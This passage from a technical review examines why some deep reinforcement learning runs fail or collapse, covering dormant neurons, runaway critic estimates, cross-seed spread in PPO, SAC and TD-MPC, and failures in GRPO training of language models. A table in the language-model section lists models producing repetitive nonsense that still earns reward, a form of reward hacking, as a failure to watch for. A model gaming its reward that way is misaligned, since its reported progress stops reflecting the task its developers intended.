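Both remedies helped on every task at two updates per step, but neither gave a clear gain at the normal ratio. At four updates per step, the critic no longer recovered even with augmentation. Ma and colleagues therefore start training at 0.5 updates per step and switch to 2 once the fraction of active units in the critic has levelled off. On the quadruped task this gave a mean of 784, better than any method in the table.

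### Inactive neurons and immobile agents

In *DrM*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of failed runs in the actor. They noticed that DrQ-v2 agents often barely move early in training, when many of the actor's neurons are also nearly inactive.

Their measure is the dormant ratio. For each neuron i in a layer, they take the average size of its output over a batch of inputs and divide it by the average for the whole layer:

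score of neuron i = (average of |hᵢ|) / (average of |h| over all neurons in the layer)

A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, set at 0.025. In a layer with an average output size of 0.4, for example, a neuron is dormant if its own average is at most 0.01. The dormant ratio is the share of all neurons that are dormant.

In a hopping agent, the dormant ratio fell as the agent progressed from lying still to crawling, standing and finally hopping. It began to fall while the return was still close to its minimum, so it gave an earlier sign of progress than the return did. Xu and colleagues also show a successful run beside a "broken" one. The dormant ratio fell in the successful run, while the agent in the broken run became immobile and never found a useful movement. This one comparison illustrates the pattern but does not establish how often a high ratio predicts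 failure, or whether dormant neurons cause the immobility or merely accompany it.

DrM, their modified agent, uses the dormant ratio β to control three things:

- Every 200,000 frames, it mixes the current weights with new random ones. The share of the old weights is 1 − 2β, kept between 0.2 and 0.9 in the default settings. An agent with β = 0.1 keeps 80% of each old weight, and one with β = 0.5 keeps only 20%.
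- It adds more exploration noise to the actions when β is high.
- When β is low, it gives more weight in the critic's targets to the best results the agent has already achieved.

Xu and colleagues report no broken seeds in 76 runs, four on each of 19 difficult tasks, but describe broken seeds as frequent in the methods they compared. The total is encouraging, since a failure rate of 4% would produce no failures in 76 runs only about 5% of the time. The evidence for any single task is much weaker, because with a failure rate of 23%, as in the estimate for walking, all four runs would still succeed about 35% of the time.

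DrM's success also doesn't show that dormant neurons were the cause. On three tasks with a simulated hand, the success rate fell by nearly 40% when Xu and colleagues removed either the weight mixing or the adjustable noise. DrM clearly outperformed ReDo on three robot-arm tasks, although ReDo targets dormant neurons more directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that changing the active neurons also helps, because it makes the agent explore.

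### Runaway value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated heavy priming and found a different underlying fault. They used SAC on a task of spinning an object with a finger, collected 1,000 records, and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. Agents that made more of these updates took longer to start learning, but many of the primed agents did learn eventually. Nikishin and colleagues had used another task and only 100 records, so the two results do not contradict each other.

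During priming, the critic's estimates became enormous. Rewards on these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no correct estimate can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The estimates were far too high even for actions in the buffer, where an overfitted critic should be accurate, so Hussing and colleagues conclude that the critic had failed to fit the early data at all. Nikishin and colleagues define primacy bias broadly enough to include this failure, and one of their DrQ examples was a critic with runaway estimates, so the disagreement is mainly about the mechanism.

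Hussing and colleagues think the trouble begins with actions that the agent has never tried. The critic's target includes its own estimate for the actor's next choice, and no record in the buffer can correct that estimate if the agent has not taken the action. A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how the error can grow. Suppose the critic multiplies one feature by a weight w, and the feature is 1 for a recorded action and 2 for an untried one. The reward is zero, and the actor would choose the untried action next. The estimate for the recorded action is w, but its target is

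0 + 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w

The target is higher than the estimate, so the algorithm raises w, which raises the target again. Adam, which these agents use to turn gradients into weight changes, can speed this up because it carries some of each change over into the next.

Hussing and colleagues tested the idea by making the actor stay close to recorded actions during priming. The estimates still grew, but much less. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates did not prevent the problem, since both estimates can grow out of control at the same time.

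The proposed remedy, penultimate normalization of the critic, makes both features in the small example equal to 1. The target then becomes 0.99w, so w shrinks towards zero, the correct value. With this change, the primed agents began to learn immediately. Across 15 tasks, normalized agents with eight updates per step performed about as well on average as agents with resets and 32 updates per step.

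Runaway estimates also occur without priming. In five ordinary SAC runs on a humanoid task, with 32 updates per step, the estimates exploded at different times, not only at the beginning. A late explosion can make a successful run collapse, and an early one could produce a failed run. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, but SAC with normalized features learned well with only one update per step. Resets can help only if the agent reaches some reward before it gets stuck.

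Even with a normalized critic, performance dropped slightly when Hussing and colleagues raised the replay ratio from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss, so the actor seems to have problems of its own, which they left for later work. On a hopping task, the agent got stuck until they replaced the two critics with one, probably because using the smaller of the two critics' estimates was too pessimistic.

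Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate runaway estimates from a gradual loss of plasticity. They trained SAC on three tasks and added random noise to what the agent observed or did. To measure plasticity, they took copies of the critic during training, set each copy an artificial task of changing its outputs by random amounts, and recorded how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of updates:

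plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A value of 1 means that the network removed all the error, and 0 means that it removed none.

On the quadruped task, most runs that did no better than random also had very low plasticity. At the highest level of observation noise, the unmodified agent's value estimates grew dramatically and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp regard this failure as catastrophic, and say that gradual plasticity loss alone usually causes a smaller drop in performance.

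Their evidence for that distinction is limited. Each curve of value estimates averages five runs, so one run with exploding estimates could account for a large rise. They also describe runaway estimates as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, so both can occur in the same run. On the humanoid task, many agents failed under heavy noise even though plasticity loss was mild and average estimates did not explode, so neither mechanism explains those failures well. On the easier task of running on two legs, noise left the critic more plastic on average, and agents with higher plasticity scored slightly worse.

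### When the reward signal disappears

An agent with healthy networks can still get stuck if nothing it does produces a useful signal. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies this in a simple auction. The agent bids in five auctions per episode against a competitor who always bids 5. If it wins, it pays its bid and receives something worth more than 5. If it loses, it neither pays nor receives anything. The best bid is therefore just above 5, but a bid just below 5 wins nothing.

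One of the algorithms they tested, REINFORCE, has no critic in its basic form. It makes each action more or less likely according to the return G that followed:

update = sum over steps of (direction that makes the action more likely) × G

If the agent loses every auction, G is zero, so the whole update is zero. The policy then does not change until random variation in its bids produces a win.

A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how quickly that chance shrinks as the average bid falls. The agents began with an average bid of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and made 250 bids between updates. If an agent's average bid falls to 4 and its standard deviation stays the same, it will still win about six auctions between updates. At an average of 3, it will win about four in a run of 500 updates. At an average of 2, the chance of even one win in the run is about 1 in 8,000. Winning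 remains possible in principle, but the agent has practically nothing to learn from.

A critic can supply a nonzero update when the return is zero, but that update may make the policy worse. Kumar and colleagues examined one agent with a critic shortly before its collapse. Under the agent's policy then, a losing bid just below 5 was worth about 10, because the agent could still win later, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates implied values of about 0 and −5 instead, so its updates pushed the actor toward losing bids.

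Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in all the runs that used the original network. Changing the policy's output function also helped, because the original function had a completely flat region. Agents with critics were harder to fix. In one setting that combined both changes, all three runs improved substantially and then collapsed. This would make sense if the critic's estimates were wrong, because limiting the size of an update does not correct its direction.

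These experiments used only three seeds per setting, too few to estimate a failure rate. They also mix collapses with failed runs. The failed runs came especially from agents whose initial bids were mostly too low. The same lack of signal can explain why both outcomes persist, but not why they begin.

### Which explanation fits the failed walkers

At first sight, critic plasticity loss does not explain the failed runs of Bjorck and colleagues well. Their agent already used data augmentation and a low replay ratio, and Ma and colleagues found little plasticity loss under those conditions. Ma and colleagues also primed DrQ-v2 heavily, with 2,000 records and 100,000 updates, and augmentation prevented most of the damage. Yet about 23% of the walkers failed, by the earlier estimate.

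But averages over five runs can miss a problem that affects one run in four. All five unmodified agents on the walker-run task seem to have learned, so there was no failed run for resets to rescue. They averaged 710 with a reported spread of 39, and one agent stuck near zero would have made the spread several times larger. Ma and colleagues found similar trends in active units across seeds on six tasks, but this is evidence against their mechanism only if some of those seeds failed. Their results therefore show that augmentation protects a typical run, but not whether the critic loses plasticity in the rare run that fails.

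The walking experiments give stronger evidence. Penalizing large inputs to tanh removed the failures, and so did normalizing only the actor, although neither method changed the critic. If the critic had independently caused the failures by losing plasticity or diverging, these methods should not have removed them. A saturated actor could still damage the critic indirectly by feeding it repetitive data. A researcher who examined such a run late in training might find low plasticity in the critic and think it had caused the failure, when it was actually a result.

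The simplest version of primacy bias also fits these runs badly. If the agents had overfit to the data gathered before learning began, the paired walkers should have had similar results, but their results were not clearly correlated. This small test doesn't rule out overfitting to data that the agents gathered slightly later.

Dormant neurons are harder to assess, because a saturated walker is also immobile. The dormant ratio cannot detect saturation directly. If every output in a layer grows tenfold, the layer's average does too, so each neuron's score stays the same, but the value entering tanh can move from the sensitive region into the flat one. An actor can be fully saturated with no dormant neurons, and an actor with dormant neurons is not necessarily saturated.

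Runaway or unstable values are a more plausible cause of failure on the reaching task, where Bjorck and colleagues saw the critic's estimates swing and normalizing the critic helped. Missing reward signals are also plausible on sparse-reward tasks, but they do not explain the walkers' failures, since the walkers earned some reward from the start. The causes of failure may differ between tasks.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

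None of these studies recorded saturation, the dormant ratio and the size of value estimates together in a large set of runs. If the earlier estimate is right, one hundred walking runs of the unmodified DrQ-v2 agent would produce about 23 failures. Researchers could record all three measures every few thousand frames and see which goes wrong first in the runs that fail. They would also need the same measurements from successful runs, since many of those appear to saturate early and then stop saturating.

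The order of events would still not prove the cause. To establish the cause, researchers could save a complete copy of each run, including its replay buffer, once the run appears stuck, and then continue several copies with one change in each. Saved copies are better than rerunning from the same seed because runs with identical seeds can diverge on different hardware.

| Suspected cause | What to record | What to change in one copy |
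|---|---|---|
| Saturated actor | Size of the values entering tanh | Scale down the actor's last layer |
| Critic that cannot learn | Share of an artificial error it can remove | Inject plasticity into the critic |
| Inactive neurons | Dormant ratio of each network | Give new weights to dormant neurons only |
| Runaway values | Largest estimates, compared with the limit of 100 | Scale down the critic's last layer |
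| Missing reward signal | Share of recent episodes with useful reward | Add successful episodes to the buffer |

Some copies should continue unchanged, because a late learner may recover without help. Suppose 12 of 20 copies recover after researchers scale down the actor's last layer, but only 2 of 20 unchanged copies do. If the copies were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so it would show that saturation was keeping those runs stuck. If the actors soon became saturated again, researchers would next examine the critic that was causing the saturation.

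## How common failed runs are in other algorithms

Bjorck and colleagues studied only one agent, DrQ-v2, whose network was unusually unstable, so their finding may apply less well to other deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The best evidence on this comes from Tanaka and Mahmood, who trained each of two other algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs.

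### Two algorithms on 59 tasks

The first algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy on that batch several times while limiting how much it changes, and then discards the batch. The second, soft actor-critic (SAC), keeps a replay buffer and rewards the agent for varied actions. Tanaka and Mahmood used standard public code and kept each algorithm's settings the same across tasks. They trained PPO for 10 million steps per run and SAC for 1 million.

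Eleven tasks came from the MuJoCo collection and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, including the five that Bjorck and colleagues chose. The agents received a short list of numbers describing the simulated body instead of video frames, so difficulty learning to process images cannot explain any failures here.

Tanaka and Mahmood define a run's performance as its average return over all training episodes. Unlike the final score that Bjorck and colleagues used, this average is lower when a run learns slowly. Suppose the return jumps from 0 to 950 in two runs, after 10% of the episodes in one and after 60% in the other. Both runs have the same final score, but the first has a performance of 855 and the second 380. A low value can therefore mean that a run failed, learned late, or learned and then collapsed.

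The 100 results for a task formed roughly a bell curve, a single peak with a long tail on one side, or two separate peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a normal distribution. About 32% of the sets of results passed. The other 68% didn't necessarily contain failed runs, because a long tail or many good runs close to the maximum score can also make a set fail the test.

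The clearest case of failed runs was PPO on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. 30% of the 100 runs failed, with a margin of error from about 22% to 40%, so the failure rate is similar to the 23% estimated for DrQ-v2's walkers. Evidently, runs also fail with other algorithms and with agents that don't learn from images.

The usual chart of an average with a band of one standard deviation on either side missed these failures altogether. A two-outcome calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that this was no accident. If a share p of runs fails and the gap between good and bad scores is d, the average lies (1−p)d above the bad score, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1−p)). The band reaches down to the failed runs only if

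√(p(1−p)) ≥ 1−p

which requires p ≥ 0.5. When fewer than half the runs fail, the band stops short of them.

### A measure of the spread

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a different measure, which they call min-max IPR-90:

IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

This measure gives the range of returns covered by the middle 90% of runs, as a percentage of the full scale. For Control Suite tasks, the scale runs from 0 to 1,000. The MuJoCo tasks have no fixed limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood set the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest returns across all their experiments. They dropped the top and bottom 5% of runs so that a single outlier could not change the result, and they admit that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis.

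PPO's and SAC's results both varied a great deal on some tasks, though SAC's generally varied less. On walker-stand, where the task is to stand on two legs, PPO's results ranged from about 200 to about 900, roughly 70% of the scale.

IPR-90 is easy to read, but it doesn't measure how often runs fail. If 10% of runs score 0 and the rest score 900, it equals 90%, and it still equals 90% if 30% of runs score 0. If only 4% score 0, the failed runs fall outside the middle 90% and IPR-90 drops to zero. It is also zero when every run fails. IPR-90 can therefore show that some runs did much worse than others, but finding out how many requires looking at the individual runs.

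For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained three supervised networks 100 times each: one to recognize handwritten digits, one to classify small photographs and one to find objects in larger pictures. The highest IPR-90 was 5%, and no run collapsed. They use 5% as a rough standard for acceptable variation.

I would not lean on that standard too hard.

Good networks score close to the maximum in digit recognition, which leaves little room for spread. The spread also depends on the choice of score, since the networks' test losses on the small photographs varied more than their accuracies. Even so, the gap is large. IPR-90 averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC on the 21 Control Suite tasks that Tanaka and Mahmood used to compare algorithms.

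### Does normalization help PPO and SAC?

Tanaka and Mahmood then tested Bjorck and colleagues' main remedy, penultimate normalization, which scales the features entering the last layer to length one. They applied it to both the actor and the critic. They also tested layer normalization alone and the two methods together, with 100 runs per task for each version.

To tell a real improvement from a case where every run got worse, they calculated two ratios for each task:

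ρ = IPR-90 with the change / IPR-90 without it

κ = median performance without the change / median performance with it

A change clearly succeeds when both ratios are below 1, which means the runs are closer together and the typical run is better.

For PPO, normalization generally either narrowed the spread between runs with little loss of performance or raised performance. On finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, penultimate normalization brought the best and worst runs closer together, and adding layer normalization brought them closer still. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

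One possible reason is that SAC had less to repair, though the experiment did not test this. SAC's actor may seldom saturate, because its reward for varied actions tends to keep the values entering tanh small, as Wang and colleagues had found. Normalized SAC might also need a higher learning rate, as the repaired DrQ-v2 did on two tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood kept the default settings after adding normalization, and they limit their conclusion to that case.

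Normalization may have improved PPO by making the policy change more slowly or by steadying the critic. It probably didn't help by stopping the features from growing without limit, because they were already bounded. This PPO network's hidden layers use tanh, so each of the 256 features entering the last layer lies between −1 and 1, and the feature vector's length can't exceed √256 = 16. The result supports using normalization with PPO, but it doesn't confirm that saturated actions were the problem.

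### Four algorithms compared

The second case study adds TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. These agents learn a model of how their world responds to actions, use it to plan a few steps ahead, and use a value estimate to account for later rewards. Tanaka and Mahmood trained each agent for 500,000 steps per run on the 48 Control Suite tasks, again with 100 runs per task.

The main comparison of spreads leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm had a 95th percentile below 200. The table gives averages over tasks as a percentage of the scale, and "end" means the last 100,000 steps.

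| Algorithm | Median, whole run | Median, end | IPR-90, whole run | IPR-90, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 26.4 | 32.1 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 39.8 | 48.6 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 40.7 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

(The medians cover all 48 tasks and the IPR-90 values cover the 21 that remained.)

TD-MPC's results varied least, although PPO had twenty times as much training. If late learners had caused most of the spread and then caught up, the spread should have shrunk by the end of training, but it grew for PPO and SAC.

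TD-MPC's low variation may come from how it chooses actions. At each step it compares 512 action sequences, only 5% of which come from its actor, the learned policy. A stuck actor would therefore do less damage than in DrQ-v2, where the actor chooses every action. Tanaka and Mahmood did not test this explanation. Normalization is a less likely explanation because TD-MPC2 uses layer normalization and varied more than the original, although the two differ in many other ways.

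Even TD-MPC missed the 5% standard, and its 95th percentile was below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood call this a failure rate of around 35%, but that figure is a share of tasks, not of runs. When nearly all runs do badly, the task is too hard for the agent in the time allowed, and even a lucky seed would not have helped much.

### Agents without an actor

The third case study covers two agents that play Atari games. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each button and usually presses the one with the highest estimate. Rainbow combines DQN with several later improvements. Neither agent has an actor that could saturate.

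DQN and Rainbow still varied between runs. Across 100 runs of 50 million steps on each of five games, IPR-90 averaged 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. In the last 500,000 steps, it was 23.6% and 20.8%. Rainbow scored much higher, with a median of 56.7% against DQN's 23.2%, and its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones. The large improvement in the typical run therefore did little to reduce the spread.

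DQN's median was lower at the end of training (20.9%) than over the whole run, and so was its 5th percentile (8.2%, compared with 11.1%). This suggests that some DQN agents lost part of what they had learned, so their runs would count as collapses rather than failed runs.

### A few bad runs, or all of them spread out

IPR-90 can be wide because a minority of runs failed or because performance varied across all the runs. These cases need different remedies. Freeing a stuck actor might rescue the failed runs on pendulum-swingup, but it would not help on a task where every agent learns and some learn better than others.

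If a minority of bad runs causes the spread, the 5th percentile should lie much further from the median than the 95th does. The published percentiles allow a rough check of this. The distances below are calculated from Tanaka and Mahmood's end-of-training averages over all 48 control tasks or all five games.

| Algorithm | From the 5th percentile up to the median | From the median up to the 95th percentile |
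|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| SAC | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| TD-MPC | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| DQN | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Rainbow | 11.1 | 9.7 |

Only TD-MPC2 shows a strongly lopsided pattern. Its bad runs lie three times as far from the median as its good ones, and its 5th-percentile run visibly failed on a sparse-reward task of balancing a pole on a cart. Part of the asymmetry may arise because good runs near the maximum score can't score much higher.

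For SAC, the longer distance is on the upper side. This would happen on hard tasks where most runs fail and a few succeed, such as the robot-manipulation task in *RLDISCOVER*, which one of three SAC runs solved. Calling the failed runs outliers would be misleading on such tasks, because they are the majority.

These are averages, so opposite patterns on different tasks can cancel out. PPO, for example, looks nearly symmetrical in the table even though its average includes pendulum-swingup. Still, the averages give little support to the idea that a few failed runs produce most of the variation everywhere. The walking task that Bjorck and colleagues studied looks more like one end of a range.

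### Newer agents built around normalization

Since 2021, researchers have made normalization a central part of several new agents. If normalization removes failed runs in general, these agents should have very few.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such network. The network normalizes what the agent observes, applies layer normalization before each block and again before the last layer, and gives information a direct path from input to output. On seven hard tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, it raised SAC's average return by 570 points. Layer normalization alone added about 150 points to an ordinary network, which suggests that much of the gain depended on combining it with the other changes.

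An improvement of that size can't come mainly from fixing a minority of failed runs. Ordinary SAC averages about 136 out of 1,000 on these tasks, so most of its runs must do badly. The new network made the tasks learnable, but we can't tell from the average how many runs still failed.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, a successor to SimBa that scales the features to length one throughout the network and does the same to the weights after every update. On the hard tasks, the sizes of its features, weights and gradients stayed steady during training, while SimBa's fluctuated widely. SimbaV2 also kept improving with more updates per step, and periodic resets made it slightly worse. This is good evidence that the network trains more steadily within a run, but it doesn't show that results are more similar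 across runs.

The main results for both agents are averages with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals measure uncertainty in the average, and they narrow as researchers add runs, even when the runs differ widely. SimbaV2's average over 57 tasks was 0.892, on a scale where 1 is roughly the target score. An agent could get that average by scoring 0.892 in every run, or by scoring 0.991 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth.

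Lee and colleagues report lower variance for SimBa in a longer test of 5 million steps, but they ran SimBa five times and SAC and TD-MPC2 three times each, which is too few to compare failure rates. They published the raw scores of every SimBa experiment with their code, so anyone could count the failures.

The SimbaV2 paper also compares two other agents of this kind. CrossQ uses batch normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread over a minibatch. BRO combines a large, regularized critic with periodic resets. Lee and colleagues used ten runs per task for CrossQ and five or ten for BRO, and again compared averages. For several older algorithms, they had only one average per task and had to estimate the confidence intervals from those averages. Even researchers who want to compare agents carefully can therefore lack the results of individual runs.

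### When normalization causes the problem

Normalization can also make an agent less stable. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) added batch normalization to PPO, and in some environments the agent's reward rose quickly and then collapsed.

They blame a difference between how the network trains and how it acts. Batch normalization uses the average and spread of the current minibatch during training, but running averages from past data when the agent acts. The same weights therefore produce two slightly different policies, and the difference grows as the agent improves and meets new situations.

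This interferes with PPO's limit on each update. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and stops encouraging the action once the ratio passes a threshold, often 1.2. In a hypothetical example, the old probability was 0.50 and the acting policy has already reached 0.65, a ratio of 1.30. If the training version of the policy gives 0.58, PPO calculates a ratio of 1.16 and keeps encouraging the action. Mohamad and colleagues restored stable training by making the last updates on each batch with the network in its acting mode.

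Layer normalization and penultimate normalization avoid this fault because they treat each example separately and work the same way in both modes. SimbaV2 has a different weakness. It rescales rewards, and without a bound on the rescaled rewards, its critic's targets can fall outside the range the critic can represent. Removing the bound lowered its average on 21 easier tasks from 0.874 to 0.824. A result for one kind of normalization in one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to results for others.

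### What would settle the question

The easiest step is to count failed runs in the data Tanaka and Mahmood have released, which include 100 runs per task for PPO and SAC. This needs no new training. For each task, a researcher could set a threshold between the score of an untrained agent and that of a good one, and count the runs that finish below it. Comparing the counts with and without normalization would show whether PPO's spread narrowed because failed runs disappeared or because ordinary runs moved closer together.

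SAC needs a new experiment that tunes the learning rate separately for the normalized and original versions, because a poor learning rate could hide a benefit from normalization. The researchers should also record the values entering tanh, since a fix for saturation can't be expected to help an actor that never saturates.

The number of runs matters as much as the design. If normalization cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the difference is about 3.7 times its standard error with 100 runs per version, but only about 1.2 times with ten. A fall from 5% to 1% is harder to detect, because the difference is only 1.7 standard errors with 100 runs per version and reaches 2.9 with about 300.

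## Failed runs when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve large language models. Unlike the agents described so far, which began with random weights, these models are capable before the first update because they have already learned to predict text from a large collection of writing, and often to follow instructions. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and each answer is an episode. A program then scores the answer, for example by running code against tests. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Such runs can be very expensive, so researchers repeat few of them. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*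 (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), training a model with 32 billion parameters once took about 44 hours on 256 graphics chips.

Some of the causes of failure described earlier don't apply here. A language model picks tokens from a list, so it has no tanh output to saturate, and GRPO has no critic whose estimates could diverge. But the model's answers can still lose their variety, or the differences in score that the model learns from.

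### When the answers become alike

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each token. H is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each.

Training tends to lower entropy because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method in 60% of its answers and by another in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. In a group of eight answers, the common method appears about five times on average, while the rare one is absent from 43% of such groups, so training reinforces the common method far more. Because probabilities must add up to one, the rare method can become less likely even though it is correct, and it then appears in even fewer groups. Eventually the model reaches what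 researchers call entropy collapse, where it writes nearly the same answer every time and has no alternatives left to reinforce.

Entropy can also fall during ordinary learning. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on failed and repaired runs, Verma (2026) treats low entropy as a collapse only if scores on separate test questions and the variation in reward have also stopped improving. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, where a step is one round of training on a batch of answers. Verma gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ as a safe learning rate for a 14-billion-parameter model and warns that 10⁻⁵ makes small models collapse.

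A common remedy is to raise the limit on how much each update can increase a token's probability. GRPO uses the same kind of limit as PPO, often a ratio of 1.2, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the limit applies. Verma recommends raising the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise slightly more. This change alone did not stabilize the search agent.

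### When every answer gets the same score

GRPO turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group + δ)

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

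How often all eight answers get the same score depends on how hard the question is. If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of eight with no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

These figures fit Verma's rule of thumb that reinforcement learning helps on tasks the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. They also show how a model could get trapped. If its success rate falls from 20% to 1%, the share of useful groups falls from 83% to 8%, so the model has less to learn from as it gets worse. The bidding agents that lost every auction had the same problem.

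Entropy collapse can also lead to this state, since nearly identical answers tend to get the same score. The training loss may then be close to zero, and Verma warns developers not to mistake this for success.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of tasks matters when training agents to repair software by reading files, running commands and editing code. In trials, a different model never solved 72.7% of the tasks in an unscreened pool and always solved 13.4%. An agent that trained on a random sample of this pool ended at its starting level. Agents that trained on tasks the other model solved only some of the time did better on at least one measure, whether they used the full range of these tasks or only the easier or harder half.

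However, the share of uninformative groups can also grow when training is succeeding. In one of their main runs, it rose from 44.7% to 51.4% because the agent solved more tasks in all eight attempts. A developer therefore needs to know whether the attempts in these groups all succeeded or all failed.

Restoring the signal may not restore learning either. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the answers got the same reward. They cut that share to about 3 in 16 by using larger groups and more random sampling, and they also trained for longer. Performance on test examples still levelled off at about the same point. They measured progress on only 60 examples, so they could have missed a small gain, but missing advantages were evidently not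 the only obstacle.

### When failures tend to appear

Verma's catalogue gives step ranges for several other failures. They come from small-scale training on one or a few graphics chips.

| Failure | Usual timing | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable updates in mixture-of-experts models | Under 50 steps | Nearly every token hits the update limit, and gradients spike |
| Repetitive nonsense that earns reward | Steps 50–150 | Reward holds or rises while a separate judge's scores fall |
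| Ever longer answers | Steps 100–200 | Length grows but accuracy stops improving |
| Drift away from the starting model | Steps 100–300 | Reward rises while scores on separate test questions fall |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. About 10% of the experts in use can change after one update, which makes the comparison between a token's old and new probabilities unreliable. This doesn't always ruin a run. Verma trained a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind with ordinary GRPO for 50 steps without a collapse.

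In three of the four rows, reward can look normal while the model gets worse at its real task. The failed walkers were recognizable by their flat learning curves, but these failures would not be, so developers need separate tests during training.

The catalogue doesn't include how often each of these failures occurs among repeated runs. Many of them come from a bad setting. For instance, if a developer uses GRPO's usual update limit with GSPO, a related method, the loss stops being a valid number at the first step. A fault like that should affect every seed, unlike whatever made only some of the walkers fail.

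### A coding agent that stopped acting

Du and colleagues describe one collapse in detail, from a diagnostic run that used a pool of 449 tasks and an older model than the one in their main experiments. The table compares the average of the first five of the 29 recorded steps with the average of the last five.

| Measure | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
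| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |

Du and colleagues say that learning ended at step 17. Over the next eight steps, the average attempt shrank from nine turns to one, where a turn is one message from the model and normally includes a command for the computer to run. In a typical late attempt, the model wrote its commands as text in its reply instead of sending them to the computer, so nothing ran and the attempt ended. The reward on separate validation tasks fell too, from 0.230 to 0.014.

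By now, nearly every group contained only wrong answers, so the updates were driven mainly by a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Entropy rose, so an alarm set only for falling entropy would have missed this collapse. A better alarm would have been a drop in the correlation between the probabilities that the system recorded when the model wrote its answers and those that it recalculated for training. This correlation fell below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the researchers stopped the run. They could not tell whether the mismatch helped cause the collapse or resulted from it.

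This was a collapse, since the model could solve some of the tasks before training began. It was watched for less time than the failed walkers. The agent was down to one turn by step 25 and the run ended at step 29, which is too soon to say that it would never have recovered. Du and colleagues did not repeat the run with other seeds, so nobody knows whether the same settings would usually work. Because of the cost, they also ran each of their three main configurations only once. Those runs used a newer model and a larger set of tasks, and all of them improved without an entropy collapse.

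### Repeated runs with similar scores

The best evidence of stability comes from Zheng and colleagues, who trained models to solve programming problems. They compared three versions of the reward, which differed in the size of the test inputs, and ran each version with three seeds at two model sizes, for 18 runs in all. After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter models solved 61.7% of problems with one version and 61.6% with another, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter models varied more, by about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

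Three scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 differ by at most one point. So none of the larger models fell far behind the others trained with the same reward, and none of the smaller ones trailed by more than about two points. If each run had a 23% chance of failing, as estimated for the walkers, all 18 runs would succeed only about 1% of the time. A failure rate that high is therefore unlikely for this recipe, although the calculation treats two model sizes and three rewards as one experiment.

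It probably helps that all the runs at a given size start from the same trained weights, which removes one of the main sources of difference between agents that start from random weights.

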